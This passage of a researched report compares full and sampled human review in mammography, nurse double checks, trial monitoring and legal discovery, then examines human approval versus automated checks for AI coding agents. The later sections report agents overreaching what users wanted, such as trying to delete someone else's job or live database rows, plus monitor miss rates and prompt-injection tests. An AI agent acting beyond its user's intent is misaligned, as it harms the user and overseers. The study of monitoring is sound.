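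Few office decisions come with a statement that a program can prove. An insurer could write its payment rules formally and have software verify that every payment follows them, but someone would still have to decide whether the rules match the policy's meaning and whether the facts on the claim form are true.

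## Trials of full and reduced checking in medicine and law

Most office decisions come with no proof that a program could verify, so managers must choose how many of them people should read. Hospitals and law firms have compared full checking with lighter checking on real work, sometimes on hundreds of thousands of cases. The results from breast screening and legal document review apply directly to automated decisions, because people in those fields work with software that has already sorted the scans or documents. Nurses who check each other's doses and monitors who check clinical trial records are mostly looking for human mistakes. Results from their work apply to software only by analogy, but they show what happens to a check when staff repeat it thousands of times.

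### Two radiologists for every scan

Breast screening programmes take X-rays, called mammograms, of women with no symptoms. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each woman's images, but several countries have too few radiologists to keep doing this, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. In Germany, the two radiologists read separately. If either sees something suspicious, a group that includes both of them decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The programme finds cancer in about six women in 1,000, so its radiologists spend nearly all their reading time confirming that nothing is wrong.

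Two readers still miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected 70 to 72 per cent of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Most of the rest are interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening. Interval cancers are the best available measure of what the readers missed, though some will have grown too late to show on the scan.

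### MASAI: one reader or two, depending on a score

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022 to either the usual screening with two readers or screening with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read scans with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

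In the AI group, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper. If only a share d of scans gets a second reader, instead of all of them, the number of readings falls by (1 − d)/2, so a 44 per cent reduction means that about one scan in eight still had two readers. False alarms did not increase noticeably. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2 per cent of the AI group and 2.0 per cent of the other group, with a false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent in both.

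*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with two readers, or roughly 82 women against 93. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. This narrowly met the trial's test, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent. Dropping most of the second readings, with AI added, is therefore unlikely to have done much harm, but the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

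Gommers and colleagues also report a detection rate of 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. This is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total found at screening or between screenings (interval cancers). Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Because the trial was randomised, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones found with AI would probably have stayed hidden for at least two years without it. Even at the most favourable end of the confidence interval, AI prevented only about 0.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women.

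Some women with these extra cancers will benefit from early treatment, but others may be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them, which doctors call overdiagnosis. The position paper presents the extra detections as a benefit, because most of the cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers that were more than two centimetres across or otherwise advanced (38 against 48). But small tumours are also more likely to be harmless, and it will take later screening rounds to find out how many were.

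The trial removed most second readers and also gave the remaining readers a new aid. It can therefore establish that the package works about as well as two unaided readers, but not that the second reader adds nothing once radiologists have the aid, because no group had both the aid and two readers for every scan. A hospital that already uses AI marks would need a comparison with such a group to decide whether it can drop the second reader.

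The score is also better at finding some cancers than others. In Norwegian data, the version of Transpara that MASAI used gave 87 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening a score of 10, but only 45 per cent of the interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5 per cent but left the second unchanged. An upgrade that helps with cancers radiologists already find doesn't necessarily help the second reader find those that the first reader is most likely to miss.

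### PRAIM: tags for normal scans and a late warning for suspicious ones

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a larger group, but without randomisation. Their PRAIM study covered 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two of the 119 participating radiologists read each scan, and each reader chose, scan by scan, whether to use an AI program called Vara. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her readers used it.

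Vara tagged 57 per cent of the scans as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5 per cent it had a "safety net", a warning that appeared only if a radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious. The warning showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist had already reached a view without help, so the warning worked much like an independent second check.

Radiologists using the program saw 2,233 of these warnings and changed their minds after 1,077. This led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnoses of cancer, or one cancer for every 11 warnings. That comes to 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, which is most of the adjusted difference the study reports between the two groups.

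| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment changes the results a great deal, especially for recalls, where a 16 per cent increase becomes a small decrease. It was necessary because some radiologists read the scans tagged "normal" in Vara and then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. Radiologists who liked using Vara may also have recalled more women generally. Eisemann and colleagues learned of the switching only during the study and had to change their analysis plan. The new method gives most weight to pairs of radiologists who read both with and without AI, and accounts for how the program had tagged each scan.

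PRAIM tested its method on a sham comparison in which there was no AI effect to find, and the method gave a difference of 0.8 per cent. This is reassuring, but the margin of error was about 11 percentage points either way, so the method could still have a fair-sized bias. Vara's maker also employs some of the study's contributors. PRAIM's 18 per cent increase in detection is convincing mainly because it roughly agrees with the result of MASAI, which assigned the AI at random.

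About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers was too small to distinguish from chance. PRAIM's published results cover cancers found at screening, and Eisemann and colleagues planned two to three more years of follow-up to count interval cancers.

### Is it worth reading the scans that look normal?

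PRAIM also provides data for a break-even calculation. In the AI group, Vara tagged 154,891 scans as normal. Radiologists read them anyway, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these scans, so reading them all twice would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer found. They also recalled about 94 healthy women for each cancer. At invented costs of $200 per radiologist hour and $300 per needless recall, finding one of these cancers would cost about $62,000.

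Whether that is too much depends on what happens to the 20 women if nobody reads their scans. Finding a fast-growing tumour a year early might easily be worth $62,000, but finding one that could safely have waited for the next screening would not be. In MASAI, one reader checked such scans instead of two, which halves the cost of reading them.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Readings would have fallen by 57 per cent and recalls by 15 per cent compared with the group without AI, and the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher. But nobody has shown that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did in the study. They might do better because cancer would be more common in those scans, or they might tire sooner without the easy scans. The calculation also misses any cancer that both the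 program and the radiologists overlooked.

The threshold in a rule like this also has to stay correct. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's program on 115,973 past mammograms from UK screening services. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the program cut reading time by 32 per cent and increased detection by 17.7 per cent. But when the researchers ran the program on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, they had to reset its threshold because the new scans differed too much from the old ones. A hospital that had relied on the earlier results to stop reading low-scoring scans would have been using the wrong threshold, which is a good reason to keep reading a random sample of those scans.

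### When the computer leaves a cancer unmarked

Radiologists may also look less carefully at a scan that a program has passed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) investigated this in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, using an older type of program that marked suspicious areas. Twenty British film readers, who had all used the program in an earlier trial, looked at 60 women's scans with its marks. Thirty of the women had cancer. The researchers chose cases so that the program missed 20 of those cancers, either by marking the wrong place or by marking nothing.

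The readers did so badly that the researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard. To find out, they showed the same scans, without marks, to 19 other readers.

| Share of women recalled | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the aid marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers where the aid marked the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers that the aid left unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
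| Healthy women (30) | 10% | 14% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the scans. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 54 per cent without it.

Readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, because the researchers thought of the second group only after seeing the first one's results. The readers with the aid were also less willing to recall anybody, including women with correctly marked cancers and healthy women. In most categories, they seem to have wanted about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations more evidence than the other group, on the scale used in signal detection theory. For unmarked cancers the gap was about 0.7, or 0.5 excluding the invisible ones. General reluctance to recall therefore accounts for a good part of the difference, but the missing marks probably also had some effect.

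The readers had reason to trust an unmarked scan. In each set of 60 cases from the earlier trial, the program had left only one or two cancers unmarked, along with six to 11 healthy scans. In the new set it left nine cancers and 18 healthy scans unmarked, so an unmarked scan was about twice as likely to contain a cancer as the readers had learned to expect. Nobody told them that the program had become less reliable, and four of the ten who returned a questionnaire thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. The same could happen in an office that installed a less reliable version of its software without telling its reviewers.

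The PRAIM results may show the same effect in ordinary work. Among scans that Vara tagged as normal, radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group and 23 per 100,000 in the group without AI. These rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, though, and the radiologists had chosen which scans to read with the program. Those in the AI group also recalled slightly more of these women, whereas they would be expected to recall fewer if they were accepting the tags without checking the scans properly. Even if the effect is real, it led radiologists to miss far fewer cancers than the safety net found, because Vara seldom tagged a detectable cancer as normal. In Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, the program missed two cancers in three, so the results show what can happen when an aid fails but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

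### Two nurses for every dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before the first nurse gives them to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answers. In a primed check, the first nurse shares some of those answers, such as the drug's name, and the second may simply confirm them.

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a study from 2021 in which observers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to children in an Australian hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70 per cent of the doses. The nurses did one for 1 per cent of those doses and a primed check for 93 per cent. Doses with a required check had 72 errors per 100, compared with 71 for doses where nurses skipped the check or left it incomplete. (An error could be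 any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so these totals include minor lapses.)

Westbrook concludes that double-checking as nurses practise it has no safety benefit, but the study supports a slightly weaker claim. Only 231 doses went without a complete check, and the results don't rule out that checking cuts the odds of an error by a third. Nurses may also have skipped checks in situations that differed from the rest. They did only 36 of the independent checks that policy required, so the study cannot show whether independent checks work.

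Nurses could also ask for a check on doses that did not require one, and did so for about a quarter of them. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. Perhaps a second check works better when a nurse has a reason to want it, but nurses who ask for one may also be more careful in other ways.

The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which cost about A$5.90 in wages. If double-checking prevented one error per 100 doses, preventing each error would cost A$590, which would be cheap for a tenfold overdose but expensive for a vitamin tablet given with the wrong instructions. Westbrook also cites a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks and saw no increase in reported errors during a 40-month study, though staff reports would not include errors that nobody noticed.

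Earlier research does not settle the question. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one did not, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, disputed the review's conclusion in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* and defended using independent checks selectively. Both positions are reasonable, since a lack of good studies is a poor argument for either abolishing a check or requiring it thousands of times a day.

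*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses after double checks and 2.98 after single checks. At 6.4 minutes a check, a second nurse would spend about 124 hours to prevent one error. The older study's error rates are also hundreds of times lower than those in the Australian hospital, mainly because the researchers counted errors differently.

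Simulations can test independent checks properly because researchers plant the errors and decide who checks. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check*, found that double checks caught more errors than single checks but still missed many. Of the pairs who double-checked, 33 per cent noticed one particular planted error, compared with 9 per cent of those who used a single check.

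A larger trial, which Westbrook also describes, had 82 nurses from two children's hospitals work both ways. They found 66 per cent of the planted errors alone and 78 per cent with independent double checks. If two people each found 66 per cent and their misses were unrelated, together they would find about 89 per cent. Part of the shortfall was due to social loafing, since nurses found fewer errors as the first of two checkers than they did alone. Westbrook's article emphasizes this drop in individual performance and does not give the overall gain, so readers could easily conclude that the pairs did worse.

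The gain came entirely from experienced nurses, who found 63 per cent alone and 83 per cent in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 73 per cent alone and 67 per cent in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. The double check added about five minutes to each set of medicines. The nurses said they could not do independent checks on a busy ward, and the Australian hospital's 1 per cent suggests they were right.

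A second nurse can also review an incorrect step without noticing the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, staff made 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step and let it through. Their records would have shown a completed check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, also warns that a documented check may not have been independent. Similarly, a click on an approval button in a claims office doesn't show that the reviewer reached an independent judgment. If the screen shows the software's answer before the reviewer has looked at the evidence, every check is primed by that answer.

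### Verifying the data from clinical trials

Clinical trials used to rely heavily on full checking. A monitor would visit each hospital and compare every entry in the trial's database with the patient's medical records, a process called source data verification. By common estimates, this on-site monitoring can take up a quarter of a large trial's budget.

In 2014 Nicole Sheetz and colleagues looked at 1,168 trials and found that staff had changed 3.7 per cent of the entries after first recording them. Source data verification, in which a monitor compares entries with the original records, led to changes in about 1.1 per cent of all entries. Most of the other changes came from automatic queries and the hospitals' own corrections. At that rate, checking 1,000 entries against the records would lead to about 11 changes, which would be very useful if they affected whether a drug appeared to work.

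Errors in a clinical trial's data usually don't change its result, but this depends on the outcome being measured. Catrin Tudur Smith and colleagues (2012) analysed a cancer trial twice, once with the data as first entered and once after full verification. The estimated effect on survival was the same to two decimal places, because hospitals seldom get a date of death badly wrong and their mistakes were not biased towards either treatment. For tumour shrinkage, which is a matter of judgement, the odds ratio in favour of the treatment fell from 2.45 to 1.67 after verification. One trial cannot show how common this is, but it supports checking subjective outcomes thoroughly and checking only a sample of the rest.

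In risk-based monitoring, clinical trial monitors concentrate on the most important data and the riskiest hospitals, and use statistics to look for odd patterns elsewhere. In ADAMON, a German study published in 2017, researchers randomly assigned hospitals in 11 trials to this approach or to intensive visits, then audited the results. Risk-based monitoring was no worse by the study's criterion, although the intensive approach involved more than twice as many visits. In both groups, however, auditors found at least one serious problem, such as a fault in how the hospital had obtained consent, for well over half of the patients. The extra visits seem to have done little to prevent these problems.

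### Reading every document in a lawsuit

In US lawsuits, each side can ask the other for all its documents on a subject. Lawyers traditionally had people read everything that might qualify. In technology-assisted review, people read a small part of a very large collection and label each document as relevant or not. Software then uses these labels to sort the rest. People may check and correct what the software picks out, but most of the documents it rejects go unchecked.

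Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, describe how little evidence supported many lawyers' assumption that full manual review was the more accurate method. When two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents from the Verizon-MCI merger, they agreed on only 28 per cent of the documents that at least one of them had called relevant. One team had found 77 per cent of the relevant documents when judged by a senior lawyer's rulings, but 49 per cent when judged by what the company had originally handed over. An office that measures its reviewers against past decisions should expect similar trouble if those decisions are unreliable.

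Grossman and Cormack then used data from a 2009 exercise sponsored by the US standards institute NIST. Teams had to find documents for mock legal requests among 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. Law students and lawyers from document-review firms read samples of the collection, and Grossman and Cormack used these to estimate the results of a full manual review. Averaged over five requests, the two technology-assisted teams they studied found 77 per cent of the relevant documents, and 85 per cent of what they selected was relevant. The estimates for manual review were 59 and 32 per cent. People on the technology-assisted teams had read about 2 per cent of the documents.

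The figure of 32 per cent makes the manual reviewers look more careless than they were. If 1 per cent of the documents are relevant, and a reviewer finds 59 per cent of those but wrongly selects just 1.3 per cent of the others, about two-thirds of the selected documents will be irrelevant.

The comparison has other weaknesses. It covers two successful teams, so it shows that technology-assisted review can beat manual review, as the title says, but not that it usually does. Cormack had helped run one of the two systems. The answer key also depended partly on appeals, in which a team could ask a senior lawyer to overrule the first reader, so errors that no team challenged stayed in it. William Webber reanalysed the data in 2011 and found that the manual reviewers varied widely and that the best were about as reliable as the technology-assisted teams. A firm with excellent reviewers might therefore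 gain little accuracy from the software, though it would still avoid nearly all of the reading.

Later results were consistent with this saving. According to the official report on the 2011 exercise, quoted in a software vendor's eDiscovery Daily Blog, several teams found about as large a share of the relevant documents as current methods could reliably measure, while reading only a fraction of the collection. Courts have also considered cost. In 2012 Andrew Peck, a New York magistrate judge, wrote that a review method should do better than the alternatives at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* lists his opinion among those citing their article.

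### Sampling the discarded documents

A legal team can estimate how many relevant documents it has missed by reading a random sample of those it discarded. Suppose it has a million documents, selects 20,000 that are all relevant, and discards the other 980,000. It reads 2,000 of the discarded documents and finds that ten, or 0.5 per cent, are relevant. That implies it missed about 4,900, so it has found 20,000 of about 24,900 relevant documents, or about 80 per cent.

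The estimate is rough because it depends on ten documents. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share found runs from about 69 to 89 per cent. Reading four times as many discarded documents would roughly halve the width of the interval.

A low error rate among the discarded documents can also mislead. If the team had selected only 5,000 documents and again found that 0.5 per cent of the discarded ones were relevant, it would have found only half of the relevant documents and missed nearly 5,000. Claims offices face the same problem when they sample payments that their software has approved, because 0.5 per cent of a very large number of payments may be more errors than reviewers caught in the payments they read.

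If the sample's readers recognise only two-thirds of the relevant documents in it, the true number missed is about 7,350, and the team in the first example has found 73 per cent rather than 80 per cent. It therefore makes sense to give the sample to the most expert reader available, without telling them which documents the software rejected.

Even a rough estimate is much better than the searchers' own impression. Grossman and Cormack describe an early study by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which paralegals searched a legal collection by keyword until they were satisfied that they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents. They had found only 20 per cent, but because 79 per cent of what they retrieved was relevant, they saw no sign of a problem. They could have discovered it only by looking at the documents they had not retrieved.

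## Human approval of AI agents' actions

People who use an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by choosing its own actions, often have to approve each action before it happens, whereas radiologists and lawyers mostly review finished work. Approval in advance can prevent irreversible harm, but one task can produce dozens of requests, most of them for harmless actions.

### Why permission requests multiply

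The best-documented example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A programmer describes a task, such as fixing a fault in a website, and the agent searches the code, edits files, runs tests and tries again if they fail. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The programmer reads the proposed action and approves or rejects it.

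Each attempt at a fix can take several commands, so a fault that needs ten attempts may lead to 30 or 40 approval requests. Programmers also run several agents at once. If one agent makes a request every two minutes, five agents make one every 24 seconds. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who use such agents at work, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

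Approving a command takes a second, but judging it can take much longer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a user who told an agent to cancel a job. The agent looked through the jobs on a cluster of computers, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command would have looked the same whether the job belonged to the user or to a colleague, so the user would have had to look up the job's owner to check it.

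According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off, so a system designed to check everything provided no human checking of commands in those sessions.

### Why a 97 per cent approval rate proves little

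Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts they see, compared with 93 per cent in the March article, but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic suggests that many people approve commands by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are careful, because most requests are safe. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer might refuse those 10 and another 20 that were harmless but unhelpful, and so approve 97 per cent. A reviewer who refused 30 requests at random would also approve 97 per cent, but would probably let all 10 dangerous ones through. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent could mean that users became less careful or that the agent got better at proposing commands they wanted.

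The plans are a useful comparison because users evidently do refuse things when they see a reason to. But a plan covers a whole task, and a user may reject it over taste, such as preferring a different design. A user has fewer reasons to refuse a request to run the tests again.

Programmers' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. Salerno and colleagues also ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Forty-eight per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent that they skimmed them, and 21 per cent that they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

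*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents. Sixty-four per cent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The lowest share for any one kind was 21 per cent, for reading passwords or other sensitive files.

Programmers who read their agents' code carefully were not much more careful about the agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Code review alone leaves a gap in protection, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Only 20 per cent of the programmers kept or audited a log of what their agents had done.

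Programmers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70 per cent against 43). The link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Warning people about past incidents may therefore do little to make them read approval prompts.

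### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic measured attention directly by planting commands it knew were dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Each worked in an environment built for the study, and partway through the session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, its automated check.

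The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the commands and the automated check blocked 89 per cent. Anthropic gives enough detail to work out how often they agreed:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. If testers had been as likely to catch the 116 commands that the check allowed as any others, they would have caught about 16 of them. Those commands were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so keeping the prompts as a backup to the check would have added very little.

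Testers refused about 17 per cent of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. This looks like the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during a long monitoring task. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

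Anthropic sells Claude Code and wants people to use auto mode, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also risked little, because they were not working on their own code. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82 per cent of people said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. An engineer protecting an employer's database would probably refuse more actions. But the testers knew they were in a study, which tends to make people more careful.

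Each person was given only one planted command, so the results also can't show whether everyone misses about six in seven or whether one person in seven reads everything and the rest read nothing. An employer would need fewer prompts in the first case and better reviewers in the second.

Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused safe commands. Ordinary users refuse 3 per cent of all requests. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8, which means they were only slightly able to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. The check blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in an earlier test, which would give it a d′ of about 3.9. Both estimates are rough because the rates come from different settings.

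Even so, real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check. The finding that the check catches more than users do is therefore more reliable than the 13.6 per cent figure.

### A cheap screen and a slower second look

Auto mode works in two stages. A fast, cheap screen judges each action it receives and leans towards blocking. A slower and more expensive review then looks again at whatever the screen flagged. In March, Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

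| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Screen and second review | 0.4% | 17% |

The second review removes nearly all false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

False alarms do little harm here, because the agent usually finds another way to do a blocked task, and after repeated blocks the software asks a person. A false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent is therefore tolerable, even though a session with 200 checked actions would have a better than even chance of at least one. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

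An organisation could also have a person do the second review. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a careful reading catches 80 per cent of the dangerous actions. If each reading takes 30 seconds of a programmer's time at $72 an hour, it costs 60 cents, so reading every request pays only if a dangerous action does more than $7,500 of damage on average. If the programmer reads only what the screen flags, about one request in 12, the threshold falls to about $680.

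Reviewing actions faster barely changes the break-even point. A five-second glance costs 10 cents, but if it catches only 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions, it breaks even at about $7,400 of damage, nearly the same as the careful reading. It would also miss most of the dangerous actions.

### Harm in ordinary sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data, and had a language model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

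These percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged 1 per cent of 100,000 manual sessions and 3 per cent of 100,000 automatic ones, the reported rates would mean serious harm in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, so auto mode would be slightly worse. That could happen if, for example, the systems often flagged sessions because a command was blocked, even though no harm followed. If they flagged a larger share of manual sessions instead, auto mode would look even better than it does now. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random and count harm in all sessions.

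Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, but Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). According to the March article, somebody who carefully approves every action by hand may be less safe after switching to auto mode. This need not conflict with the 13.6 per cent figure, because an engineer who expects one important change and sets aside half an hour for it has a very different job from a tester facing a fiftieth routine prompt. Such an engineer could plausibly do much better, but Anthropic's study did not test this.

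### Outside tests and critics

Two outside firms have worked with Anthropic to test auto mode against attacks. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, wrote artificial attacks for the check to catch. After Anthropic used some of the results to improve the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. It tried 72 attacks ten times each against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Repeated tries at the same attack are not independent tests, so n in the 3/n rule is 72, and the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4 per cent for attacks of this kind. With the check switched off, an average of only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded. The perfect score is therefore mostly due to the models,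 and the test shows little about what the check adds.

The programmer Simon Willison, who writes often about the security of AI agents, accepts that constant requests for approval wear people down and that auto mode is the better option. But Willison (2026) points out that the check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, doubts that it could stop every kind of prompt injection, and asks for more independent confirmation. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, because that would limit the damage however well the checker worked.

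Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the study with planted commands. The nearest independent experiment is Yan's, which Salerno and colleagues describe. 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions using individual approvals, automated review or rules they had written in advance. The rules stopped fewer overreaching actions than either other method. When writing rules, people mostly chose to have the agent ask them, so they still had to make those decisions during the day. People explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. This fits Anthropic's finding that people approve things they should refuse, but it doesn't confirm the size of the gap between people and an automated check.

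### Finding errors in an agent's record

A person can let the agent finish and then review its trace, the record of what it did, instead of approving each step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser.

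In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

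One participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the browser showed only two. A trace is the agent's own account of its work, so checking that work independently requires looking at the website too.

The second study tested three ways of summarising the trace. Each participant judged nine finished answers, six of them wrong.

| Summary | Wrong answers spotted | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
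|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Of the summaries, the checklist did best, but people spent about a third longer on it, and its tasks may have been easier because each summary came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart, which emphasized process the most, gave people the least help in finding errors within a step.

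For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace and compared this design with the original display. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, too small a change to mean much with so few people. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. Participants did find errors faster with the new design, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

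The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old display. The green ticks on the checklist may be part of the reason. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's trace, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task again themselves. Few people would do that in ordinary work, so users would probably catch fewer errors there.

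Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 per cent of the runs, the trace contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run.

A separate program that checked the trace for contradictions might therefore catch many failures early. But the model that did the analysis had been told that every run had failed, and Wang and colleagues did not look at successful runs. Those runs may contain apparent contradictions too, and a program that flagged every one would bring back the false alarms.

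### How much review different agents need

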